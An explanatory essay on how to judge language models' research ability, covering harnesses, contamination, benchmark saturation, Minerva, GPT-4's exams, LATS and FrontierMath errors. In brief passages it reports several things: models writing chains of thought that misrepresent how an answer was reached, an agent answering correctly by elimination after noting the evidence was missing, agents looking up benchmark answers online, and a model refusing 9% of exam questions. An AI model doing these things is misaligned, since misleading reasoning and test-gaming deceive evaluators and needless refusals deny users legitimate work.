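# Which tasks would show that a language model can do hard research work?

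## What does it mean to say that a model can do hard research work?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text a small piece at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their makers first train them on enormous collections of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions, and then train them further by rewarding good answers. People mostly use the models for everyday writing and programming, but the models now also attempt research, including proving theorems, analysing data and drafting scientific papers. People still disagree about how much of the difficult part they can do. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from the words, because "research" covers several different kinds of work and "can do" doesn't specify how much the work cost, how much help the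 model had or how often it failed.

Most current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. When a user asks for 17 times 24, a model may write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can do a long calculation as a series of short ones, which helps a lot on hard problems. But the steps may not show how the model reached its answer, because a model can write a tidy derivation for an answer it reached some other way.

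An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as code execution or search. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the output is added to the text that the model reads next. This loop can run for days. The software that keeps it running, called the harness, splits up the work, supplies the tools and calls the model repeatedly. It also controls settings such as how much of the earlier work is shown to the model again and when to end an unsuccessful attempt.

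Details such as the harness can change a result by a surprising amount. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models, and its scores are usually published under the model's name alone. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which only the harness changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another, a difference of 9.5 points. The six leading models differed by at most 4.9 points when they all used the same standard harness.

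Zhang and colleagues conclude that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. That may be right for some comparisons, but it doesn't establish which harness is best. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that no harness led consistently on a set of hard tasks, and that an advantage with one model did not carry over to another. The same paper cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, a gap that reflects the software connection rather than ability at the tasks. A score therefore describes a model in a particular harness and is a poor guide to how that model would do in a different one.

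### The stages of research

Published schemes divide research into different stages. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) starts with idea generation and literature review, then moves to experiments, figures and writing. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a scheme for mathematical work, treats its four stages as separate dimensions, so a person may write the final paper without having checked every step in it. Six stages are enough for judging models: choosing a question, finding the relevant literature, forming an idea, testing or proving it, judging the result, and explaining it.

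Suppose a doctor notices that patients who have hip surgery on a Friday seem to stay in hospital longer than patients who have it on a Tuesday. She chooses a research question when she decides that this deserves a month of her time. She looks for earlier studies of weekend staffing, then forms the idea that Friday's patients start walking a day late because the physiotherapists are off on Sundays. To test it, she pulls three years of records and compares the two groups. Next she has to judge what she found, which is the hardest step, because surgeons may schedule the frailest patients at the end of the week, and that would explain the longer stays instead. Last, she explains the result to whoever draws up the rota.

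Her study could be turned into an exam question that provides clean records and asks for the difference in average stay, adjusting for age. The answer is a single number, which a computer can mark. A model that gets the number right every time can do the calculation, but we don't know whether it would have noticed the Fridays or considered the frail patients, because the examiner did that work while writing the question.

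A model that gives the right answer may not have done the calculation. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record the activity of genes cell by cell. They then asked the same questions after removing or reversing the relevant evidence in the files. Agents running on Claude models answered 95% of 18 such questions correctly with the data and 83% with no data. One question asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The answer was PECAM1, which Zhang and Li had deleted from the file. The agent wrote that the gene was missing, chose it anyway as the only option left, and got full marks.

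Zhang and Li also computed a stricter figure. It counted a correct answer only if the agent changed it or flagged a problem when the evidence was removed, and switched to the newly supported answer when the evidence was changed to favor that one. By this rule, the figure fell from 95% to 41%. The gap is large enough to take seriously, even though there were only eighteen questions and the short list of options makes elimination easy.

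A more direct comparison of the stages comes from Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*. They took 152 papers chosen for talks at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and made three tasks out of each:

- Given the earlier papers and a general direction, propose an idea.
- Given the human authors' idea, plan the experiments.
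- Given the idea, the plan and the findings, write the paper.

A language model scored the agent's output from 0 to 1 against a checklist of items from the real paper. The agent scored 0.29 for ideas (counting only its best idea for each paper), 0.36 for experiment plans and 0.65 for writing, so testing the writing alone would have given too favorable a view of the agent. Its best ideas fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the research problem but only 12% of those about the method.

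These marks measure how closely the agent's work resembles what the human authors did, but a different idea might have been just as good. The writing task also gives the agent far more of the answer than the idea task does, so some of the difference in marks comes from the set-up. And the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that Si and colleagues chose because its training data stopped before the papers appeared, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Still, the results show that one agent, on one set of papers, can look competent or weak depending on the stage.

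### Long work and hard work

"Hard" is also ambiguous. A task can be hard because it has many steps or because the solver must find the method. If the doctor had to adjust 40,000 records by hand, she would need weeks of patience and accuracy, but she could follow a textbook at every step. The thought about physiotherapists might take her ten seconds, but no textbook procedure would produce it. These tasks require different abilities, and a long chain of thought is mainly evidence that a model can carry out many steps of a known method.

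In practice they mix, as Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and asked OpenAI's models to prove or refute each one. A conjecture is a mathematical statement that somebody has proposed and nobody has yet proved. Many of the answers were counterexamples, single cases in which the statement fails. Of the GPT-5.6 models' counterexamples that passed a check, about 60% were "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. The rest were standard constructions. Some were very simple, such as a graph with a single point, and probably worked because the mathematicians had forgotten to write down a condition.

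Working through the standard list is useful, and mathematicians do it themselves, but it is a known method. The newer GPT-6 Astra Pro received only the conjectures that the earlier models had failed to settle, and its counterexamples typically involved a less obvious choice or a longer argument. This is only weak evidence, because there were just six counterexamples and a language model sorted them.

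Solving an open problem, one with no known solution, therefore does not necessarily require a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a small change to existing methods, which everyone had missed, may solve even a famous open problem. Experts can need a long time to tell whether a solution contains a new idea or only a change of this kind.

### What a score leaves out

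Contamination means that some or all of a task's solution is in the model's training data or in sources it can look up. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks in that programming benchmark. Contamination comes in degrees. At one end of the range Adamczewski and Bloom describe, the model repeats a solution from its training data. Towards the other end, it recombines published techniques, which can be legitimate research, since human mathematicians also work from the literature.

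A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. If the five best models all score between 96% and 97% on a few hundred questions, the ranking among them is mostly luck. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation with the index $S = e^{-R^2}$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the error expected in that gap from the limited number of questions. The index is 1 when there is no gap, about 0.37 when the gap equals the expected error, and about 0.02 when it is twice the error. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined were saturated. Models can also bunch together at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, and there a better model may spread the scores out again.

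Autonomy is the degree to which a model did the work without human guidance. If the doctor specifies the comparison and a model runs it, the model has very little autonomy, however good the analysis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 5 and would place that model at level 1, which covers one bounded task. At level 5, a system identifies important problems and pursues them with no human intervention in the discovery. The scale does not measure merit, so a system could reach level 5 while producing worthless papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which a system qualifies as an autonomous research agent if it, and not a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. Many systems meet this definition even though a human chooses the question and judges the result.

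Calculating a success rate requires a denominator, the number of problems attempted. Five solved problems are a 50% success rate out of ten attempts but only 0.1% out of five thousand. Jenne and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 conjectures, which provides a denominator. The models proposed answers to 125 of them, and 84% of those answers, about 105, survived a review by a fresh copy of the same model. No human expert verified these answers, so 105 out of 200 is the rate of plausible answers, and the rate of correct answers is probably lower.

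### Tao's template

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) is an essay based on a public lecture that Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. In it, Tao states the claim about AI and research without specifying the details. At some point soon, some AI tools will manage some research-level tasks in some branches of mathematics. They will do so for some amount of money, under some amount of human supervision, with some rate of success and to some standard of correctness and quality. Each "some" can be specified in different ways, so the claim covers many conjectures, and a person can believe one and reject another.

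Tao doesn't fill in the blanks and distinguishes only weak forms from strong ones, because his essay is about what mathematics is for. He does complain in passing that announced results tend to leave several blanks unfilled. The entries below illustrate how much two versions can differ.

| Blank | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| When | by the end of 2026 | within three years |
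| Tools | one leading model in a purpose-built harness | any widely sold model |
| Expense | hundreds of dollars per attempt, most attempts failing | less than a researcher's time would cost |
| Supervision | people choose each problem and state it precisely | people name a broad area and read the results |
| Tasks | prove or refute a given statement | every stage, from question to explanation |
| Fields | mainly number theory and combinatorics | most of mathematics |
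| Success rate | a few in a hundred | more than half |
| Quality | a correct proof, perhaps not yet understood by anyone | a correct paper that specialists learn from |

The weak version of the claim is already true. Adamczewski and Bloom took 68 open conjectures from a collection of problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave each model one attempt per conjecture, with $300, 72 hours and no human guidance. Proofs had to be in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68, and four other models settled none. Further attempts with the same model, less systematic and often with bigger budgets, brought its total to 5. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main run. Because the additional spending settled more conjectures, a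 success rate is hard to interpret without its cost.

Someone who cites those proofs as evidence that AI can do research mathematics means the weak version. A colleague who replies that it clearly can't, because it failed on most of the list and a person picked every problem on it, is denying the strong version. Both are right, and their claims don't contradict each other. They would have a real disagreement if they first agreed on the entries and then gave different odds.

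The template still works outside mathematics, but the entry for correctness is harder to fill in. No program can confirm that frail patients do not account for the Friday gap, the way Lean can confirm a proof. Two competent people in the doctor's field may therefore read the same study and disagree about whether it is correct.

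## What did Minerva, GPT-4's exam results and LATS show?

Google's Minerva and OpenAI's GPT-4 are language models. LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is a kind of harness that runs a model many times and chooses among the results. All three date from 2022 to 2024, and the models of 2026 far outperform them. They still matter as history because people took their scores as evidence that language models could reason, and later work has shown which parts of that evidence were weak.

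Most of the scores came from four benchmarks that already existed:

- MATH has about 12,000 problems in middle-school and high-school mathematics, each with a short final answer.
- GSM8K has simpler word problems, of the kind that ask how many apples are left.
- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams.
- HumanEval has 164 small programming tasks in the language Python. A computer marks each program by running it on test cases.

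### Minerva

Google researchers built Minerva by further training PaLM, a general-purpose language model, on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical text (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*). A token is a small piece of text, often a word. About 17.5 billion tokens came from web pages containing formulas and 21 billion from papers on the preprint server arXiv. The researchers removed most of the formatting code from the web pages but kept the mathematical notation, so the model saw whole equations during training.

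They did this with three sizes of PaLM, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For MATH, the model read four worked examples and then wrote out its own solution, with no calculator. The extra training raised the largest model's score from 8.8% to 33.6%. Even the smallest Minerva, with about 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1%, so on this test, training on the right kind of text helped more than making the model over sixty times larger. The reverse was true on GSM8K, where the small Minerva scored 16.2% and the large PaLM 56.5%.

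A second improvement, majority voting, required no training. The model solves a problem several times, and a program takes the most common answer. Suppose the right answer is 12, and of ten solutions, four end in 12, two in 10, two in 14, one in 8 and one in 21. A single attempt has a 40% chance of being right, but the program will choose 12. Voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually few ways to get it right, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another. When too many of them agree, voting makes things worse. If five of the ten solutions had contained the same mistake and ended in 10, the program would have chosen 10, and extra attempts would only have made that result more certain.

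Lewkowycz and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem from the largest model on MATH and a set of university problems, and fewer on the other tests. The MMLU row covers only the science and mathematics subjects.

| Test | PaLM 540B | Minerva 540B, one attempt | Minerva 540B, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| University course problems | 7.1% | 17.6% | 30.8% |
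| GSM8K | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | 58.7% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

On GSM8K the mathematical training added only about two points, and nearly all the gain came from voting.

The university problems are the closest thing here to advanced work. The team collected 272 problems from courses that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology publishes online, on subjects such as differential equations, special relativity and solid-state chemistry. They kept only problems whose answer was a number or formula that a program could check, and left out those that asked for a proof or an open-ended explanation. That was sensible for a benchmark, but it removed the problems that most resemble what a mathematician does.

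The marking program checked only the final answer. It accepted $\sqrt{3}/3$ for $1/\sqrt{3}$, but it ignored the reasoning, so two errors that cancelled out would have earned full marks. To find out how often this happened, Lewkowycz and colleagues read the answers that the middle-sized model, with 62 billion parameters, gave to 100 MATH questions. They estimate that about 8% of its correct answers rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning. The rate was below 5% for the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 30% for the hardest. These figures are rough, with only twenty questions per level, but one would expect the rate to rise with difficulty. Marking by final answer is least reliable on the hardest problems, which are supposed to show the most about a model's ability.

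There is another figure in the paper that I find more informative than the headline scores, and it concerns the same middle-sized model.

Majority voting gave Minerva 43.4% on MATH, but at least one of its 256 attempts ended in the right answer for 84.5% of the problems. Some of those answers were right by luck, and after correcting for that, the team estimates the figure is above 68%. So for roughly a quarter of the problems, the model wrote a sound solution but majority voting didn't select it. Producing a correct solution and recognising it are different abilities. An outside checker such as Lean can verify proofs, which is one reason mathematics has suited language models so well.

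Lewkowycz and colleagues also took 201 problems that the middle-sized model solved and the smallest did not, and sorted the smallest model's mistakes. Incorrect reasoning accounted for 82, incorrect calculation for 70, misunderstanding the question for 22 and using a false fact for 16. The sample leaves out every problem that neither model solved, so it shows which mistakes the larger model avoided but shows little about the hardest problems. Even the largest Minerva was weak at arithmetic, getting over 80% of ten-digit additions right but only a little over 20% of eighteen-digit ones.

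An obvious worry was that Minerva had simply seen the problems before. The team made three checks, all with the middle-sized model:

- They took 100 problems that the model had solved with the most agreement between attempts, and searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for similar text. They read the 250 closest matches and found none of the problems.
- They changed the wording or the numbers in twenty problems that the model had solved. Its accuracy showed no clear preference for the originals.
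- They discarded solutions that closely resembled the official ones and counted the votes again. The score held up.

Together, these findings make wholesale memorisation unlikely. The model could still have memorised solutions to individual problems, since the search covered only the web pages and not the much larger body of text on which Google had first trained PaLM. The solutions do depend on memorised facts such as trigonometric identities, as Lewkowycz and colleagues point out, but this is no objection because a student's solutions depend on them too.

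### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's results on exams written for people as percentiles, the share of human candidates who scored lower. The best-known exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI placed at about the 90th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was at about the 10th.

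| Exam | GPT-4 percentile | GPT-3.5 percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | about 90th | about 10th |
| Graduate Record Examination, verbal | about 99th | about 63rd |
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal, 2020 | 99th–100th | 31st–33rd |
| Advanced Placement Calculus BC | 43rd–59th | 0–7th |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing | about 54th | about 54th |
| Advanced Placement English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
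| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 6th–12th | 10th–19th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | below 5th | below 5th |

The lower half of the table got much less attention. GPT-4 did very well on exams that reward broad knowledge but poorly on those where a candidate has to find a method. On the AMC 10 it got 5 of 25 questions right, which is what random guessing among five options would produce. On Codeforces it solved nothing in about half of the simulated contests, even with ten attempts at each problem. On LeetCode, a site with practice problems for programmers, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems and 3 of 45 hard ones.

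OpenAI checked for contamination by taking three random 50-character strings from each exam question and searching for them in the training data. It then rescored each exam without the flagged questions and reported the lower of the two scores. The check flagged none of the bar exam questions, 39% of those on the LSAT, the law-school entrance test, and 100% of the essay questions on one exam. Removing the flagged questions made little difference overall, and the LSAT score went up. On HumanEval, the check flagged 25% of the tasks, and GPT-4's score fell from 67.0% to 65.6% without them.

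This is decent evidence against word-for-word copying, but a string match can miss a slightly reworded question or flag one whose answer was never in the data. OpenAI gave no details of the training data, so nobody outside could repeat the check. OpenAI also deliberately included some of GSM8K's practice problems in the training data, and it advises readers to treat the resulting 92.0% as between a score on a fresh test and a score after special preparation.

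The bar exam percentile had a separate problem, which was the comparison group. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that GPT-4's score of 298 is around the 90th percentile among candidates who took the exam in Illinois in February. Most February candidates have already failed in July, and they score well below average. The same score is at about the 68th percentile among July candidates. Martínez estimates that it is at the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and between the 45th and 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 is at about the 15th percentile among those who passed.

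According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve because the examiners publish no official percentiles, and the researchers who first ran the exam reject his conclusion. But the argument about February candidates doesn't depend on the bell curve, and OpenAI never documented how it arrived at its figure, so the lower estimates seem more believable. Martínez also reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays had been graded.

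Even an undisputed percentile would be weaker evidence of a model's abilities than of a person's. A law graduate who does well in the bar exam can probably also interview a client and notice what the client has left out, because these abilities tend to occur together in people, but they may not in a model. Martínez adds that the exam's multiple-choice questions don't resemble a lawyer's work, and that for a model trained on a huge amount of text, a closed-book exam is in effect an open-book one.

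### Long multiplication

Some of the enthusiasm of early 2023 went well beyond exams. The paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* gave people the phrase "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) quote the "sparks" in *Faith and Fate*, but they also report that GPT-4 was right only 59% of the time when asked to multiply two three-digit numbers.

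Dziri and colleagues offer two explanations. First, they argue that the models had not learned the rules of multiplication and were matching pieces of a calculation to pieces they had seen in training. A person who follows the rules to multiply 7 by 49 works out that 7 times 9 is 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6, then works out that 7 times 4 is 28, adds the 6 and writes 34 in front of the 3. The same few rules work for numbers of any length.

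To test this, they trained GPT-3, an older model, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps didn't help with the larger problems. The intermediate calculations in problems the models got right had usually appeared more often in the training data than those in problems they got wrong. The models also learned shortcuts. For instance, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get that digit right without doing the rest of the multiplication.

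On a type of problem that the trained model had not practised, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one error in the chain of thought. The marking program for Minerva would have accepted all of these answers.

The second explanation is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and mistakes are independent and never repaired, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With 98% accuracy per step, a 30-step calculation comes out right about 55% of the time, and a 100-step calculation about 13%. Dziri and colleagues prove more careful versions of this result and conclude that such models may be inherently limited on long problems.

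The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed accuracy per step and on errors going uncorrected. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the 30-step calculation succeeds 97% of the time, so an improvement in the model that looks modest can greatly raise the success rate. An agent can also run a multiplication as code, or submit a proof to Lean, read the error message and fix the faulty line. Dziri and colleagues restricted their claim to models used without such help, and suggested adding planning and refinement. Their 2023 work found a real weakness in models working alone and in one pass, but the proofs of Erdős conjectures described earlier show that models with tools can overcome it.

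### LATS

When a model writes one chain of thought, each step builds on the ones before it, so a bad step harms everything after it. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) lets the model go back and try something else. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that earlier programs had used to play the board game Go.

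The search builds a tree. At its root is the task, and every other point in the tree, called a node, is the task plus the actions taken so far and their results. Returning to an earlier node is easy, because the software only has to give the model the earlier text again. LATS repeats six operations until it succeeds or uses up its budget:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the software moves down the tree, choosing one branch at each level, until it reaches a node that has no branches yet.
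2. **Expansion.** The model proposes several next actions from there, usually five. The environment, such as a website or a program that runs code, carries them out and returns the results.
3. **Evaluation.** Each new node gets a value. Part of it is a score that the model gives after seeing the result, and part reflects how often the model proposed the same action.
4. **Simulation.** The search continues from the most promising node until the attempt ends, and the environment reports how well it went.
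5. **Backpropagation.** The software uses that outcome to update the average value of every node along the path.
6. **Reflection.** After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and later attempts include the note in their input.

Selection has to balance two aims. It should return to branches that have gone well, and it should also try branches that it has barely explored. For each branch $s$ with parent $p$, the software computes

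$$V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

and takes the branch with the highest total. $V$ is the average value so far, $N$ is the number of visits and $w$ sets how much exploration counts. Say the parent has had 8 visits and $w$ is 1. Branch A has a value of 0.6 after 6 visits, and branch B has 0.4 after 2. For A the total is $0.6 + \sqrt{2.08/6}$, about 1.19. For B it is $0.4 + \sqrt{2.08/2}$, about 1.42. The software chooses B, although A has done better so far, because two visits are too few to write it off.

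If the attempt through B fails and earns 0, B's average drops to $(0.4 \times 2 + 0)/3$, about 0.27, and the parent has 9 visits. The totals become about 1.21 for A and 1.12 for B, so the next attempt goes through A. If $w$ were below about 0.46, the software would have chosen A in the first place.

On HumanEval, LATS with GPT-4 solved 92.7% of the tasks, the best published result at the time, against 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. Each node in the search tree was a complete program. The model wrote a small set of tests for each task, and a program's reward was the share of them it passed. The official tests played no part in the search and were run only at the end, on the one program it had chosen. The reward was imperfect, since a model that misunderstands a task may write tests with the same misunderstanding.

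WebShop is a simulated online shop with more than a million products, in which an agent must buy something that fits a description. LATS, running on GPT-3.5, scored 75.9, compared with 53.8 for ReAct, a simpler method in which the model alternates between thoughts and actions along a single path. The score is the average percentage of the requested features that the purchased item had. LATS bought an item that met every condition in only 19 of the 50 tasks (38%), compared with 59.6% for human experts. A model trained specially for the shop managed 45% despite a lower average score, so whether it ranks above LATS depends on whether nearly right purchases get any credit.

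The third result, from LATS, needs the most care because the environment told the agent whether each answer it gave was correct. The test used 100 questions from HotPotQA, whose answers require two or more Wikipedia passages. ReAct with GPT-3.5 got 32% right and LATS got 63%, or 71% in a version that first tried to answer from memory. Zhou and colleagues openly state that they provided this feedback, because they wanted to see how well each method used good feedback, and the other methods received it too. Running ReAct 250 times reached only 42%, so the search did contribute something. Still, 63% is the success rate of an agent that can keep guessing until it is told it is right, and a person with a real question wouldn't have that feedback.

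The HumanEval result has held up less well. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran LATS and compared it with a much simpler method, which asks GPT-4 again, up to five times and with slightly more randomness each time, if a program fails the example tests in the task description. LATS solved 88.0% of the tasks for $134.50, while the simple method solved 93.2% for $2.45. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that nobody had shown that planning and reflection caused the gains on this benchmark, because the papers proposing them had not tried the simpler, cheaper method. They leave open that planning and reflection may help on harder programming tasks, which seems right, since repeated attempts already solve most of HumanEval and leave little for search to improve.

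### From test questions to research

Minerva was good evidence that training on more mathematical text and allowing more attempts per problem make a model better at exercises. GPT-4's exam results showed wide knowledge but much weaker problem-solving. LATS showed that a model can use feedback, though on HumanEval a method that needed far less computation used feedback just as well.

None of these tasks was research, and making them harder would not alone have changed that. As with the exam question based on the doctor's study, someone else had already chosen and stated the problem, and the result was checked against an answer key or a set of tests.

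Combining many attempts with a reliable check did carry over to research. This is powerful wherever the check doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. Lean can confirm a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before, whereas the HotPotQA environment could only confirm answers its makers already knew.

These benchmarks now do little to distinguish the best models. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was far above the 70.7% of the best earlier language model tested in the same way, and several models now score above 90%. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval as saturated and finds that developers' recent reports include them less often, although HumanEval still separates models to some extent. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores for MMLU or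 for MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. Developers may leave out a test for other reasons, such as cost, but many have moved to harder question sets such as GPQA.

Akhtar and colleagues list top scores on MATH-500 between 98.2% and 99.2%. If those are the best and fifth-best scores, their saturation index is about 0.92, which they call very high. That value depends on their debatable choice to use the square root of the number of questions, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. This makes 500 questions count as about 22. If all 500 counted, the same scores would give an index of about 0.14. A one-point gap between two models may therefore reflect a real difference, but it amounts to five problems of a kind that both solve nearly every time.

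## What can questions with known answers measure?

Once the leading models could answer nearly everything on MMLU and GSM8K, specialists began to write harder questions. Four of the resulting benchmarks come up constantly in claims about research ability:

- GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
- Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions on subjects from hummingbird anatomy to Biblical Hebrew.
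- FrontierMath has mathematics problems in four tiers. The first three run from undergraduate level to problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level.
- FrontierScience has one track of contest-style science problems and another of small research tasks.

As with the older tests, the person who wrote each question already knew the answer.

### Building a hard test

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from original problems with full solutions. The writers were 42 former medallists and coaches from the international science olympiads, which are contests for school students, and 45 scientists who had a doctorate or were working towards one. At least one other specialist checked each olympiad-style problem, and at least two checked each research task. When a writer and a reviewer couldn't agree, OpenAI discarded the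 question. It published 160 of more than 700 questions and kept the rest private. If a model later does much better on the published questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the published ones in training.

OpenAI also tried the draft questions on its own models and changed or threw out those that the models got right. This keeps a test useful for longer, but low scores at launch partly result from this selection. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it also puts OpenAI's models at some disadvantage against other companies' models.

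Questions should be hard to guess and hard to look up. GPQA describes its questions as "Google-proof", meaning that a web search is not enough to answer them, but each has only four options, so random guessing scores 25%. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, has no answer options. The model submits a short program that outputs the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, and gets one point or nothing, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of the 338 problems private. However, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the original problems and can see the solutions to all but 50 of those, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

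The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public, and search engines have indexed copies of them, according to Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, so an agent that can search the web may find the answers. A summary of Anthropic's tests, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the company blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had a second model check the transcripts for answers that the first had looked up. Flagged answers counted as wrong. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them under these rules.

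### Early and recent scores

The recent scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model.

| Benchmark | Early score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 39% (GPT-4) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | below 10% (all leading models at launch) | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1, with tools) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro, version 1) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, version 2) |

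Human specialists scored about 70% on GPQA. GPT-4 scored well below that in 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Recent scores are for GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of its questions, on which the six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA clearly saturated.

Humanity's Last Exam still separates the models but ranks them in an unexpected order. GPT-6 Astra leads on the other two tests but scores only 57.2% on this one. One likely reason is that many questions require obscure facts, such as how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird.

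A score can even combine answers from two models. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. In some tests, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the refused questions, and Fable 5 ranked at or near the top. It ranked significantly lower when testers counted refusals as failures.

The rise on FrontierMath Tier 4 is the most striking, because these problems can take experts weeks. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 private problems in each of two runs. Four were the same in both runs, so it solved 8 different problems in total. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48. GPT-5 Pro solved 3 of those 28 and 5 of the 20 that Epoch had held back, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the access had helped. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the current version.

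### The errors in FrontierMath

Between those two scores, Epoch found that much of its answer key was wrong. In October 2025, it assumed in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that 10% of the problems had errors. It considered this cautious because it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Version 2, released in June, corrected 135 problems and dropped 12 more, for a total of 147, or 42% of the original 350.

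An error in the key usually lowers a score, since a model that finds the true answer gets no point. Suppose a fraction $e$ of the questions have a wrong key and a model solves a fraction $p$ of the sound ones. If its answers never happen to match a wrong key, its score is

$$S = p(1-e)$$

If a third of the answer keys are wrong, a model that solves 90% of the questions with correct keys scores 60% overall, and one that solves 60% of them scores 40%. The two models stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 20. Even a model that answers every question correctly scores only 67%. Something similar seems to have happened with FrontierMath. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that fixing the errors raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

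Faulty questions do more harm as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the failures. Suppose 100 of a test's 300 questions have wrong answer keys. If a weaker model fails 180 questions and a stronger one fails 120, the wrong keys cause 100 of the failures in each case. Someone studying the stronger model's failures to learn what it can't do would mostly find the test writers' mistakes. Epoch estimated in October that about 20% of the problems were out of reach for the models of the time, and some of those were probably impossible to get right as written.

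A model can also match a wrong answer key, either because it made the same mistake as the problem's author or because it has seen the key. A high score on such questions would therefore be suspicious.

The corrections can't account for most of the rise on Tier 4. Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. Even if GPT-5 Pro had solved all 12 corrected problems in its first run and the old answer key had marked them all wrong, the model would have scored 18 out of 41, or 44%, which is less than half of GPT-6 Astra's score.

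### Marking the steps as well as the answer

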